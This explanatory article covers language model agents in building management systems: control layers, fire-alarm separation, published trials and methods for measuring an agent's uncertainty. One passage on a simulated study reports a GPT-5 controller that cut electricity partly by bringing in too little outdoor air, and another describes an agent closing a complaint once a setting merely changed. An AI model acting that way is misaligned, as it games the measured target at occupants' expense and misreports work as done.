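# How language model agents that control building systems should act under uncertainty

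## Building control systems and what a language model agent does in them

A building management system is the network of controllers and software that runs a building's heating, ventilation, cooling and related equipment. It measures temperatures, moves valves, keeps schedules and raises alarms, and it usually needs few people to look after it. Since 2023 researchers have tried adding language model agents to these systems. In such an agent, a large language model (the technology behind ChatGPT) repeatedly reads data, chooses an action and carries it out through software tools. The agent can take a complaint in plain English that a floor is too cold, check the temperatures there and turn up the heat. It can also act on a false reading from a broken sensor or misunderstand the complaint. The same networks often connect to doors and fire alarms, so how the agent should act when it doesn't know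 the state of the building or what people want is partly a safety problem.

Building automation systems are more common in large buildings. According to *AI-Optimized Building Controls*, a project page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), 60% of US commercial buildings above 4,600 square metres have one, compared with 13% of smaller ones.

### From the sensor to the operator's screen

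In a room that should be at 21 °C, a sensor sends the temperature to a controller, a small computer that compares the reading with the target, called the set point. If the room is too cold, the controller signals an actuator, a motor that opens a hot-water valve or moves a damper (a flap in an air duct). The room warms, and the controller compares the new reading with the set point. Engineers call this a closed loop. Most such loops use PID control, which combines the present error (the difference between the reading and the set point), the error built up over time and how fast the error is changing.

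Thousands of these loops need coordination. The Whole Building Design Guide (WBDG) describes three levels of it. Field-level controllers serve a device or a small area. System-level controllers run major plant, such as an air handling unit, and direct the field controllers below them. The management level gives operators their screens, alarms, histories and schedules. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) instead describes five levels, from field devices to a central computer. According to WBDG, a system-level controller can keep working if it loses contact with the management level, so an agent that works through the management level can crash without shutting down the heating.

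The layers also run at very different speeds.

| Layer | Job | Rough pace |
|---|---|---|
| Local controllers | Hold a set point | Under a second to a few seconds per decision |
| Supervisory software | Choose set points and schedules | Minutes or longer |
| Language model agent | Read, interpret, write, check | Seconds to minutes per cycle |

The first and last rows come from *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 66 studies and rated none of them ready for routine use. In one of those studies, an agent controlling chillers (the machines that make cold water) took about two seconds per control step. That is fast enough to decide which chillers to run but far too slow to steady the pressure in a duct.

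An agent at the supervisory layer can usually afford to respond slowly because room temperatures also change slowly. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give the simplest model of a room, in which the temperature changes at a rate equal to the net heat flow into the room divided by the room's heat capacity. Suppose the heating fails in an empty office at 21 °C when it is −5 °C outside and there is no sun. If the room takes 20 hours to close 63% of the gap to the outdoor temperature (an assumed figure for a heavy building), it cools by about 1.3 °C in the first hour. That gives an agent time to reason or ask somebody. A server room allows less time because its machines keep producing heat after the cooling stops.

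### Heating, doors and fire

Nearly all research on building agents concerns heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC). The central machine in an HVAC system is the air handling unit. Its fans draw in outdoor air and mix it with air returning from the rooms, in proportions set by dampers. The mixture then passes over coils of hot or chilled water on its way into the rooms. A boiler heats the water, and an electronic valve controls how much of it flows through the heating coil. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe typical settings in which supply air stays at about 13 °C all year and rooms are kept at 21 °C from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. and 15.6 °C overnight.

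Door access control uses simpler equipment but leaves less room for error. A reader scans a card, a controller checks it against a list of who may enter and when, and an electric lock opens or stays shut. Within a second or two, a wrong command lets the wrong person in or locks someone out or in.

Fire detection is separate from both. The diagram in *A Guide to Fire Alarm Basics*, a fact sheet from the US National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), shows a complete system with its own smoke and heat detectors, pull stations, control unit (the fire panel), speakers and strobe lights, plus a secondary power supply and a line to an outside monitoring station. Relays, which are electrically operated switches, connect the panel to the lifts, fire doors and smoke control equipment. Smoke control uses fans and dampers, often the same ones that normally ventilate the building, to keep smoke away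 from people trying to leave.

*Integrating Fire Alarm Systems with Building Automation and Control Systems* (Bushby, 2001), a paper from the US standards institute, explains why buildings keep a separate fire alarm system even though the building management system already has sensors and wires everywhere. The alarm has to work while other systems are failing. A testing laboratory must also test and list the equipment, which is expensive and slow, and thermostat makers don't want to pay for it. Finally, only authorised people should be able to silence or reset an alarm, which is harder to guarantee when many workstations can send messages to the panel. In 2001, the two systems were usually connected through a gateway, which let other systems read from the fire alarm while shielding it from interference. The panel sent commands to the building through relays that overrode the normal controls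 of doors, fans and dampers.

Rules have limited how fire alarm systems connect to building automation, some more strictly than others. An early-2000s edition of the Department of Defense's *UFC 3-600-01*, the fire protection criteria for US military buildings, required fire detection to stand alone and allowed a connection to building management only for monitoring. The 2005 standards for US federal civilian buildings, in GSA's *7.9 Fire Alarm Systems*, prohibited integration with building automation, except for mass notification. *Rescission of PBS P100 Facilities Standards* (Hardy, 2025) withdrew the whole set of civilian standards and directed new projects to the general model codes. Under NFPA 72, the national fire alarm code, even the relays must be listed and stay within the panel's electrical limits, as Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Integrating Fire Alarm Systems* explains.

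The separation was never total, and Bushby wanted less of it. Relays could switch a simple fan on or off, but newer ventilation systems vary their airflow continuously, and shutting a damper suddenly while a fan is running can damage the ducts. Bushby proposed that the fire panel command a smoke control mode and leave the HVAC controllers to manage the equipment. In a building set up this way, an agent with access to fans and dampers is working with equipment that people depend on in a fire, even if it can't write to the fire panel.

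### An example building

The cases that follow use an invented building, a ten-storey office with four air handling units and a gas boiler. The boiler supplies hot water to the units and to small reheat coils near the rooms. The server room has its own cooling. The entrance and stair doors have electric locks. A certified fire alarm panel sits behind a gateway and has relays to the locks, fans and dampers.

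A language model agent works through the building management system. It can read every point on the network. A point is a single value, such as a temperature or a valve position. The contractor who installed the agent also gave it broad write access, which covers temperature set points, schedules, door lock commands, and some valve and damper positions. It can read the fire panel but can't write to it.

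Honeywell, a large maker of building controls, launched a commercial version of this arrangement in October 2026. The product puts agents on top of the systems that heat, cool, secure and power a building. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*, reported that it has manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, and that Honeywell has not switched on the autonomous mode. The company's technology chief said he would not deploy the agents without the company's control system in place.

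### One turn of the agent's cycle

At ten past eight on a January morning, someone on the sixth floor sends a message: it's freezing in here.

The agent first reads points. Many buildings use BACnet for this, a shared protocol that represents each device as a set of objects with properties. A program gets a temperature by reading an object's present_value property. The BACnet standard has 60 object types, according to *Enhancing Attack Detection Capabilities in BACnet/IP Networks Using Machine-Learning Models* (2026). These include sensor inputs, access zones and life safety zones. A thermostat and a door can therefore be represented in much the same way on the network, and carelessly granted write access could cover both. In this case the agent finds the room at 18.4 °C, its set point at 21 °C, the reheat valve fully open, and the boiler water at 48 °C.

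Next the agent interprets this information. Raising the room's set point, the obvious response to the complaint, would do nothing because the valve can't open any further. It's more likely that the water is too cool. Last week, in similar weather, the boiler ran at 65 °C, and someone has since lowered its set point to 50 °C. This interpretive step is the reason for using a language model. *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems* (2025) argues that, compared with rule-based programs, such agents can interpret vague requests, break them into tasks, call functions and turn the results into a plan.

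The agent then chooses a tool call. A language model produces only text, so the agent writes a structured request that names a function and its inputs, such as a request to set the boiler water to 60 °C. Ordinary software around the model receives the request and either carries it out or rejects it. That software is a natural place to limit what the agent can do. In *OptAgent* (2026), a research framework for building operations, a configuration file lists the tools each agent may call.

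If the software accepts the request, it writes the value to the boiler's controller. The agent then has to check whether the value took effect and whether its diagnosis was right. It checks the value by reading the point back, because BACnet ranks competing commands by priority and another command may outrank the agent's. Checking the diagnosis takes longer. If it was right, the water should be hotter in perhaps twenty minutes and the room warmer within the hour. An agent that closes the complaint right after the read-back has confirmed only that the setting changed.

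### Set points and direct commands

In that example the agent changed a set point, but it could have tried to open the boiler's gas valve instead. The difference between these two actions is one of the most important things about how an agent connects to a building.

When a set point changes, the local control loop still runs the equipment. In *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024), a heat pump's own controls adjust compressor and fan speeds to hold the indoor temperature, and the supervisory program only changes the target. *BESTOpt* (2026), a simulation framework for buildings, uses the same arrangement, in which component controllers for fans and pumps track reference values from the level above. A direct command bypasses the local loop, so whoever issues it must also monitor the result.

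The temperature of the mixed air in an air handling unit is an average of the outdoor and return air temperatures, weighted by the share of each. If the outdoor air is −5 °C and the return air is 21 °C, a mixture with 31% outdoor air is 13 °C, which is the temperature the supply air should be. An agent could write a set point of 13 °C or command the damper to the position that gives 31%, and at first the results would be identical. Suppose the agent then loses its connection and the outdoor temperature drops to −15 °C by nightfall. A control loop with the set point will have reduced the outdoor share to 22% and will still deliver 13 °C. If the agent commanded the damper instead, the damper won't have moved, so the mixture will be just under 10 °C and the boiler will burn gas to make up the difference. If the agent had left the damper fully open, air at −15 °C would be blowing onto a coil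 full of water, which could freeze.

Neubauer and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their review, between low-stakes commands such as comfort set points and high-risk ones such as equipment sequencing or an emergency boiler shutdown. The distinction is useful, but a set point can still do harm if its value is wrong. If an agent sets a server room's target to 40 °C, the local loop will regulate the room to that temperature. Locks don't fit the distinction because they have no target for a local loop to approach. Unless the agent works through schedules and access lists, every instruction it gives a lock is a direct command.

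### When the data are missing

If the temperature sensor in a server room stops reporting, an ordinary controller follows the rule its programmer wrote for that case. It might hold its last output, or run the cooling at full power and raise an alarm. The rule may be crude, but the controller applies it the same way every time, and an engineer can read it before anything goes wrong.

An agent chooses its own steps when a room temperature reading looks doubtful. It may read the point again, estimate the temperature from the air leaving the room, find a work order for replacing the sensor, and sensibly leave the cooling alone. It may also rely on an out-of-date work order from last month and leave the cooling alone while the room overheats. It may not respond the same way each time. In guidance for operators of critical infrastructure, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security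 agencies, note that engineers usually build randomness into language models, so the same input does not always give the same output, and that the models can produce plausible but false data. Neubauer and colleagues cite a building study in which a team of agents gave recommendations that varied from run to run. The two agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in systems that control physical equipment. They place the typical use of such models in the business network, working on exported data, some way above the level at which an agent would write commands to a boiler.

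The agent's ability to improvise is also the reason to install it, since a fixed rule could not have connected a cold room on the sixth floor with a change to the boiler. Engineers therefore have to decide, for each piece of equipment, how much of the agent's conduct under uncertainty they should fix in advance and how much they can leave to its judgement.

In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition that can injure people or damage property, such as a freezing coil or a stair door that won't open. A safe state is a condition of a piece of equipment in which a given hazard is absent or acceptably small. The default action is what the system does when the agent is uncertain, stops responding or fails. Whether a state is safe depends on the hazard. An unlocked stair door is a safe state when the hazard is people being trapped in a fire, but it gives no protection against an intruder.

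## What language model agents have done in buildings so far

Language model agents have controlled very little real equipment. Most of the evidence comes from simulated buildings, and in the main trial in a real office, people set the thermostats by hand to the values the model chose.

### What the published studies cover

Neubauer and colleagues selected 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models in HVAC from those listed in Scopus by the end of March 2026. Of these, 32 concern energy modelling, in which a language model writes or edits the input files for a building simulation. Only 15 concern control. Twelve of those took place entirely in simulation, one used past data from a commercial building, and the other two describe the same trial in a Japanese office.

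Four papers in the collection report short trials in real buildings. Two of them are about the same Japanese office, so there were three trials. Neubauer and colleagues reserved the rating "ready now" for papers that reported sustained use in routine operation, and none did. They rated three papers near-term, meaning that the idea works but still needs field testing or integration, and 63 research-only. The near-term papers are the two about the Japanese office and one about a tool that extracts data from the documents of 13 buildings but does not control any building systems.

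One reviewer assigned all the ratings, and members of the review team disclose that they helped write the paper on the document tool. The ratings of near-term or research-only therefore deserve less weight than the number of real trials, which anyone can check. Counting real trials still takes some care. One study of a hospital's chillers is presented in its own paper as a field study, but Neubauer and colleagues found that the agent had run in a simulation matched to the plant. In that simulation, the agent saved 1.9% more energy than an expert's policy.

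### Four levels of responsibility

The review also sorts the studies by who has the last word over an action.

| Level | What the model does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommends an action | Decides and carries it out |
| Draft | Writes code, a report or a set of parameters | Reviews the result before use |
| Low-risk autonomy | Sends commands such as comfort set points | Gives no prior approval |
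| High-risk autonomy | Sends commands that affect safety, such as an emergency boiler shutdown | Gives no prior approval |

No study in this literature gave a model high-risk autonomy. Four gave it low-risk autonomy, all in comfort control or advice. According to Neubauer and colleagues, all four acknowledge that the model's predictions are fragile, and none includes a formal safety analysis. This is good evidence that researchers have been cautious, but it doesn't show how an agent would perform with high-risk commands.

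Neubauer and colleagues want designers to choose an agent's level of autonomy explicitly instead of accepting whatever the installation allows. Nobody chose the level for the agent in the ten-storey office, which has had high-risk autonomy since its first day because the contractor's broad write access covers door locks and some damper positions. The level also depends on where a command takes effect, since even changing a set point is high-risk in the server room. An engineer therefore has to assign levels point by point rather than giving the whole agent one level.

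### A real office in Yokohama

*Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial behind both control papers. The trial took place in a 322-square-metre room in Yokohama with seven heating and cooling units and about 19 people on an average day. It ran from 15 January to 9 February 2024 and again from 26 February to 8 March, about five and a half weeks in total.

Every two hours during the working day, software prompted GPT-4 with the temperature near each unit, the current set points, an estimate of each unit's power use, the outdoor temperature and the sunlight. The prompt also included comfort votes from the people in the room, on a scale from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot), and a record of earlier settings and what followed them. In a second version, it also included another model's description of a floor plan marked with temperatures and people's positions. GPT-4 then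 chose a set point for each unit or switched it off.

The model's answers varied, so the researchers asked it each question ten times and used the most common answer. The prompt gave an allowed range, such as 18 °C to 26 °C, but the model could ignore it. The actual safeguard was that operators double-checked each setting and people entered it by hand, so the model's role was what the review calls advice.

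| Control | Electricity per day | Discomfort score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 23 °C, automatic mode | 82.4 kWh | 1.18 |
| Model with text only | 42.9 kWh | 0.87 |
| Model with text and floor plan | 53.6 kWh | 0.87 |

The text-only version used 47.9% less electricity than the baseline, and its discomfort score was 26.4% lower. The score is a root mean square of the votes, so hot and cold complaints both raise it and strong complaints count for more. The weather probably didn't inflate the saving, because it rose from a raw 39.5 kWh a day to an estimated 49.5 kWh when Sawada and colleagues adjusted for outdoor temperature and the number of people.

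The weak part of the experiment is its baseline, which held 23 °C all day regardless of the weather or how many people were in the room. On the afternoon of 7 March, when the room was already between 23 °C and 26 °C, the model switched off four units and set the other three to 20 °C. A simple rule that lowers the target and turns off heating in warm areas would have achieved some of that saving. The trial didn't test such a rule, so it can't show how much of the 47.9% saving required a language model. The different kinds of control also ran on different days, and the reported averages imply only about five days of baseline.

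Conventional optimisation has done nearly as well elsewhere. Sawada and colleagues cite a two-month trial in another real office, where model predictive control cut HVAC energy by 40%. This method uses a mathematical model of the building to predict the next few hours and picks the commands with the best predicted result. But somebody has to build and calibrate the mathematical model, and avoiding that work is a large part of a language model's appeal.

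The evidence on comfort is weaker than the evidence on energy. Few people voted early in the morning, and few votes came from some areas. Occupants could also know when the model was controlling the building, because they changed the thermostats themselves.

Missing votes affected the control as well. The text-only version had no sign other than votes that anyone was present, so it could switch off a unit while people were sitting near it. The version with the floor plan kept the heating on in one area near the windows where the map showed people but nobody had voted. Overall, it used a quarter more electricity than the text-only version. Some of the text-only version's extra saving may therefore have come from not providing heat that people wanted but never asked for. The discomfort score counts only votes, so it would miss their discomfort.

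### Three simulation studies from 2026

Newer studies use stronger models and better comparisons, but in simulated buildings. They also differ in how much they let the model decide.

In *ThermoLLM* (Bhatt, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a language model chooses heating and cooling set points for a simulated single-storey office with five zones. Every 15 minutes the model receives current readings, the last ten steps of history and a map of which sensor, thermostat and air unit belongs to each zone. It then plans set points for the next 75 minutes, but the software applies only the first 15 minutes of each plan. A checking program rejects any answer that is badly formatted or out of range and hands that step to a simple rule-based fallback controller. Neubauer and colleagues had found no such fallback in the prototypes they reviewed, so this is a step forward.

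Bhatt and colleagues ran ThermoLLM for one week in January and one in June in the climates of Chicago, New York and Arizona. They compared it with fixed rules, two controllers that learn from data and an earlier language model controller called DARLIN. ThermoLLM came first in all six weeks on a score that weighs energy and comfort equally. In the Chicago winter, conditions with ThermoLLM fell outside the comfort range in 5% of samples taken while the building was occupied, against 13% with DARLIN and 62% with the fixed rules. The fixed rules were probably badly chosen, given the 62% figure, so DARLIN is the more informative comparison. In June the fixed rules kept people slightly more comfortable than ThermoLLM did in all three places, but used the most energy.

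The checking program used the fallback in about 0.07% of steps, or roughly once a fortnight. This suggests that the agent's outputs were almost always correctly formatted and within range, but the program can't detect a set point that is within range and wrong for the situation. The six test weeks covered different climates and seasons but did not include a broken sensor or a misleading work order, which are the cases where an agent's judgement matters most.

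In *Hierarchical Control Framework Integrating Large Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Zhong, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave the model a narrower job. They simulated a seven-zone office in Hebei, China, where each zone has a fan with four speeds, so there are 4⁷, or 16,384, possible combinations every five minutes. A small language model, fine-tuned (trained further) on the building's records, lists the plausible speeds for each zone. On one typical day, this left an average of 18% of the combinations. A second controller, which learned by trial and error in the simulator, then picks one of the remaining combinations.

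| Who chooses the fan speeds | Occupants predicted to be dissatisfied | Energy per day |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 27.7% | 134.5 kWh |
| Large language model alone | 15.6% | 157.4 kWh |
| Best learned controller alone | 12.0% | 157.1 kWh |
| Small language model restricts, learned controller picks | 7.3% | 140.9 kWh |

The combination kept people more comfortable than any controller acting alone. Only the small language model used less energy, and it did so by leaving people too warm. Zhong and colleagues conclude that structure matters more than model size. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the models acting alone were off-the-shelf and lacked the extra training. A separate test better supports the restriction itself. When the researchers picked fan speeds at random, limiting the choice to the model's list cut energy use by 22% and predicted dissatisfaction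 by 24%.

When used for safety, this design could leave the command needed in an emergency off its list. The model learned what is plausible from about two weeks of ordinary operation in August 2021, which may not have included that command.

In the third study, the model controlled the equipment directly. *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model* (Shioda, Terashima and Nagai, 2026) simulated four rooms that share one air handling unit. Every five minutes the model commanded seven devices: four room dampers, the outdoor-air damper, the chilled-water valve and the supply fan. Over five summer days, the simulated system used 6.8% to 7.4% less electricity under GPT-5, which had no training on the building, than under a strong set of standard industry rules.

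It did so while bringing in less outdoor air, and it kept carbon dioxide within limits less often than the rules did. Cooling hot outdoor air takes energy, so a controller can look efficient by ventilating too little. A controller that had learned in the simulator saved less electricity (4.5%) but did better than the rules on both temperature and carbon dioxide, so comparing the two on electricity alone would favor the worse controller.

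Shioda and colleagues then tried to teach the task to a smaller model that could run inside the building. They had it propose commands, simulated the consequences and rewarded the better proposals. After 200 rounds of training it controlled the rooms no better than before. It couldn't reliably predict how a command would change temperature and carbon dioxide before or after training.

They also tested a learned scoring program as a substitute that needs less computation than the full simulation. Across 470 proposed commands, its scores had a correlation of 0.9995 with the simulated outcomes. But when it compared several commands for the same situation, it picked the best one in only 7 of 30 cases. Most of the correlation came from distinguishing easy situations from hard ones, which doesn't help in choosing a command. An engineer who wants a second program to vet an agent's commands should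 test how well it picks the best command for a given situation.

Accuracy also varies a lot between tasks within one system. The energy-management assistant in *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems* was right on 86% of device-control requests and 49% of cost estimates. An error in about one of every seven control requests is tolerable for a lamp, but not for a lock on a stair door.

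### Why response time limits the agent's role

The models in these studies answer within seconds. Bhatt and colleagues measured an average of 4.1 seconds per request, and Zhong and colleagues 2.3 seconds per step. Neubauer and colleagues reviewed studies in which fault diagnosis took 2 to 5 seconds and searching building documents took 5 to 20. For an agent that chooses set points every 15 minutes, a four-second wait is less than half a percent of the interval.

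A fast loop is different because the correction arrives after the situation has changed. Suppose a duct's fan controller normally removes 63% of a pressure error in two seconds. In the simplest model of such a loop, the error grows if the delay exceeds about 3.1 seconds, or 1.6 times those two seconds. The controller keeps correcting in the same direction after the pressure has passed its target, then reverses too late, and the swings get larger. With a delay of 4.1 seconds, the language model would make the duct pressure unstable even if every answer suited the reading it had received. Slower corrections would restore stability, but the pressure would then take longer to return to its target after each disturbance.

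Zhong and colleagues reduced the average wait to 0.09 seconds by storing the model's answers and reusing them in similar situations. Unfamiliar situations still took up to 2.4 seconds. An average can hide the delays that matter most, because an unfamiliar situation is often one where something has gone wrong. An engineer should base the time limit on the slowest answer and let the fallback controller act when the limit passes.

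Frequent requests are also expensive. ThermoLLM made one request every 15 minutes, which cost about $13 a week, or roughly two cents per request. At that price, one request per second would cost about $12,000 a week. Models will get faster and cheaper, but there is little reason to have an agent control duct pressure when an ordinary local controller already does it well for almost nothing.

### Commercial products

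Neubauer and colleagues left out preprints and vendor demonstrations, and they warn that they may have missed the most advanced systems and the deployments that failed as a result. Their search also ended before the commercial launches of autumn 2026. A count of published studies is therefore a poor measure of what companies have installed or how often those systems have caused trouble.

The review could not have covered Honeywell's October launch. Lichtenberg's report on it is largely the company's own account. By that account, the autonomous mode is still off, which is consistent with the caution in the research. The semi-autonomous mode is harder to place among the four levels, because it isn't clear from the name which commands go out without approval. A buyer should ask for a point-by-point list of those commands before connecting the product to locks, fans or a boiler.

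## What an agent can be unsure of, and how it can measure its doubt

Suppose the agent in the ten-storey office reports that it is 70% sure of its next action. That number doesn't show how to resolve its doubt. If a sensor may be broken, the agent needs another reading, but if a request is unclear, more readings won't help and it needs to ask the sender. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 papers, makes this objection to single confidence scores and matches each source of doubt with its own remedy. The table below applies the same idea to a building.

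| What is uncertain | Case in the office | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor reading | One server-room sensor reads 34 °C and the other 22 °C | Another reading, from a separate device |
| What a point refers to | A valve labelled "sixth floor" has served the fifth since a refit | A check of the drawings |
| The effect of an action | Nobody knows how much hotter boiler water will warm the sixth floor | A small, reversible trial |
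| What someone wants | A tenant writes, "Open up the fourth floor on Saturday" | A question |
| The agent's own judgement | The same complaint leads to a different diagnosis on a second run | A check from outside the agent |

Different kinds of doubt need different remedies. When a sensor goes stale, it stops measuring but its last value stays on the network, so its readings look the same as those from a room where conditions are steady. Reading the sensor again returns the same number. The agent needs to check a device that doesn't share the sensor's wiring.

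A mislabelled point gives accurate readings of the wrong place. Language models are fairly good at interpreting cryptic point names, but Neubauer and colleagues found that the models make more mistakes on complex equipment and unusual naming, and only partly recover which equipment serves which space, so a person still has to check. The drawings may also be out of date, in which case somebody has to inspect the building in person.

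As a trial, the agent can raise the boiler water from 50 °C to 53 °C, watch the sixth floor for an hour and then put the setting back. It should check the label first, because a trial on a mislabelled point might move a smoke damper. It shouldn't run trials on locks, since relocking a door does not remove someone who has already walked in. The boiler trial also can't show why somebody lowered the set point last week, which the agent can learn only from a person or a work order.

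The tenant's message could be a request to unlock the doors, run the ventilation or both, and no sensor can show which. The agent can settle this by asking the sender, unless the message was forged, in which case the reply is useless too.

The agent's own judgement is the hardest thing for it to check. The energy assistant described earlier got only 74% of scheduling requests right, and a model may not detect the error in a wrong schedule it wrote. An engineer could review the schedule instead, or an ordinary program could calculate whether the proposed heating is physically possible.

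### Two sensors in the server room

Suppose each server-room sensor has a 1% chance of being faulty on a given day, and there is a 0.2% chance that the cooling has failed. These are invented figures. One sensor reads 34 °C and the other 22 °C, so at least one is wrong. There are two main explanations:

- The cooling works and the high sensor is faulty: 0.998 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.00988.
- The cooling has failed and the normal-looking sensor is faulty: 0.002 × 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0000198.

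The ratio is about 500 to 1 in favour of a false high reading. The sensor fault rate cancels out, because each explanation needs one broken sensor. What remains is simply the odds that the cooling is working. (Both sensors could be faulty, but that barely changes the result.)

The calculation assumes that a broken sensor is as likely to give a false normal reading as a false high one. If sensors freeze at a normal value ten times as often as they jump to a high one, the odds fall to 50 to 1.

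It also assumes that the faults are independent, which can cause a much larger error. Suppose half of all cooling failures come from a network fault that stops the cooling and also freezes the second sensor at its last value, 22 °C. The overall chance of a cooling failure is still 0.2%, but the second sensor now reads normal in at least half of real failures. The odds that the high reading is false therefore drop from 500 to 1 to about 10 to 1.

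Suppose a third sensor, on separate wiring in the air leaving the room, also reads hot. If all the faults are independent, the odds are still 5 to 1 that the room is fine, because two false alarms are more likely than a cooling failure plus a broken sensor. With the shared network fault included, the same three readings give odds of 10 to 1 that the room is overheating. An agent that doesn't know which devices share a network switch can therefore reach the wrong conclusion even if its arithmetic is correct.

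Even 500 to 1 may not justify ignoring the alarm, because the decision also depends on how much a ruined server room costs compared with a phone call.

An agent can make the same mistake when it combines its confidence across several steps. Lin and colleagues give an example in which two steps each succeed half the time. Multiplying gives a one-in-four chance that both succeed. But the true chance is a half if both succeed when the same coin lands heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other tails. In the office, an agent might be 90% sure of its diagnosis and 90% sure of the test that confirmed it, but the test confirmed nothing if both relied on the same mislabelled valve.

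### Stated confidence and calibration

The simplest way to measure an agent's doubt is to ask it for the percentage chance that its answer is right. These percentages are calibrated if they match the agent's success rate, so that it is right in 70% of the cases where it reports 70%. Researchers usually test this by grouping answers by stated confidence, finding the gap between each group's average confidence and its success rate, and averaging the gaps. The result is called the expected calibration error.

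A useful confidence score has to be calibrated, and it also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An agent that gets 86% of control requests right could report 86% confidence every time. It would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help in deciding which requests to check.

Agents tend to rank cases by risk better than they estimate the probability of success. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of prompting agents for their confidence. With all three, the stated confidence consistently exceeded the success rate, but the scores still helped sort safer cases from riskier ones. An engineer could use the scores to decide which actions to review first, but would have to correct them against real outcomes before treating them as probabilities.

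Tools can increase or reduce a model's overconfidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model either web search or the ability to run code. They looked at questions the model got wrong with and without the tools. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence in these wrong answers was 88% without search and 95% after training to use search. On a set of competition mathematics problems, its average confidence fell from 97% without code to 87% after training to use code. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the tools' feedback, because search returns noisy text, while running code gives a definite result.

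If this carries over to buildings, an agent that has just read an old work order may become overconfident, while one that has run a heat calculation may not. The study included no building tools, and the model had only 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The remedy may hold up better than this finding. Xuan and colleagues trained three small models with a reward that always favoured right answers over wrong ones and penalised confident wrong answers more. This reduced calibration error by up to 68%, with little loss of accuracy.

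An agent can also go from underconfident to overconfident as it works. Lin and colleagues had an agent answer 300 questions by searching documents in up to six steps. At each step, it estimated the chance that its final answer would be right. These estimates were on average 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high by the sixth. Only 15 runs reached the sixth step, so the last figure is rough, but the shift was clear. Pooling the estimates from all the steps largely hid this shift.

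The long runs were mostly the hard cases. The agent succeeded in 77% of the runs that ended after three steps and in 13% of those that reached six. A formula based only on the step number was better calibrated than the agent's own estimates, although slightly worse at ranking. The model dates from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Still, a step counter is easy to add, and an agent that is still working on a cold room after many steps is a good candidate for outside help, whatever confidence it reports.

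### Repeated runs and token probabilities

An agent can also measure its doubt by how much its answers agree across repeated runs. In the Yokohama trial, for example, the spread of GPT-4's ten answers to each question could have served as this measure.

The building study discussed earlier shows how much results can vary between runs. In *Exploring automated energy optimization with unstructured building data*, Xiao and Xu (2024) gave a team of agents a building's energy audit with the engineers' recommendations removed. They ran the system three times, with the models at their lowest randomness setting. Each run produced between 15 and 30 recommendations, and the three runs covered 82%, 55% and 64% of the engineers' original recommendations.

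The runs with low coverage were not necessarily wrong. An expert judged the recommendations reasonable, and some of them pursued the same aims by other means, such as adding variable-speed drives to equipment that the engineers wanted to replace. Average coverage was above 94% for each of three other buildings. But anyone who had run the system only once on the first building could not have known that a second run would give a different list. Neubauer and colleagues conclude that tests based on a single run systematically overstate reliability.

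Variation can also be larger than the differences researchers are trying to measure. In *Large Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control*, Demirel, Fernengel and colleagues had a language model choose every five minutes which of four learned controllers should run a simulated heat pump. They tested 77 combinations of randomness settings for five simulated days each. For one model, average scores ranged only from about 210 to 214 across the settings, while the standard deviation between days was 20 to 25. Some of that spread probably came from the simulated conditions and not the model. Either way, five days are probably too few to identify the best setting.

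A more basic weakness of agreement is that it measures consistency rather than accuracy. If a server room's sensor is stuck at 22 °C, ten runs that read it will all report that temperature, even if the room is hotter. Using several agents doesn't necessarily help, because agents with similar training can make the same errors.

Deciding what counts as the same action is also hard. Heating set points of 21 °C and 21.2 °C are practically the same, but unlocking door 4 is very different from unlocking door 5, even though the commands differ by only one character. A program that measures agreement therefore has to compare the consequences of the commands, which requires knowledge of the building.

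An agent can measure its doubt without repeated runs by using token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. But a sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer sentences tend to score lower however sensible they are. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Robots That Ask For Help*. They had the model list possible actions as options A to D and added E for anything not listed. The model then had to choose one letter, and the probabilities of the five letters served as its confidence in each option.

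These probabilities can also be badly wrong. One of the models, GPT-3.5, was biased towards the letters D and E regardless of what they stood for. Ren and colleagues therefore used the probabilities only as input to a method that does not need them to be accurate.

### Conformal prediction

That method is conformal prediction, which returns a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate. It is older than language models, and Ren and colleagues appear to have been the first to use it to decide when a language model's plan needs human help. One of their examples was a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there was a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. For a building agent, the method would work like this:

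1. Collect past cases typical of the agent's work and have a person mark the right option in each. Ren and colleagues used 400.
2. Record the probability that the model gave to the right option in each case. Subtract it from 1 to get a score, so that a high score means the model gave the right option little weight.
3. Choose a target, such as 85%. Multiply it by one more than the number of cases and round up, which gives 401 × 0.85 ≈ 341. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 341st.
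4. In a new case, keep every option whose probability is at least 1 minus that score.
5. If exactly one option remains, act on it. Otherwise, ask a person.

Suppose the 341st score is 0.80, so the agent keeps options with a probability of at least 0.20. For the message about the fourth floor, the model gives 0.46 to unlocking the doors, 0.31 to running the ventilation, 0.15 to doing both and 0.08 to everything else. Two options remain, so the agent asks the tenant which one is right. If the model had given unlocking the doors a probability of 0.90, only that option would have remained, and the agent would have unlocked them without asking.

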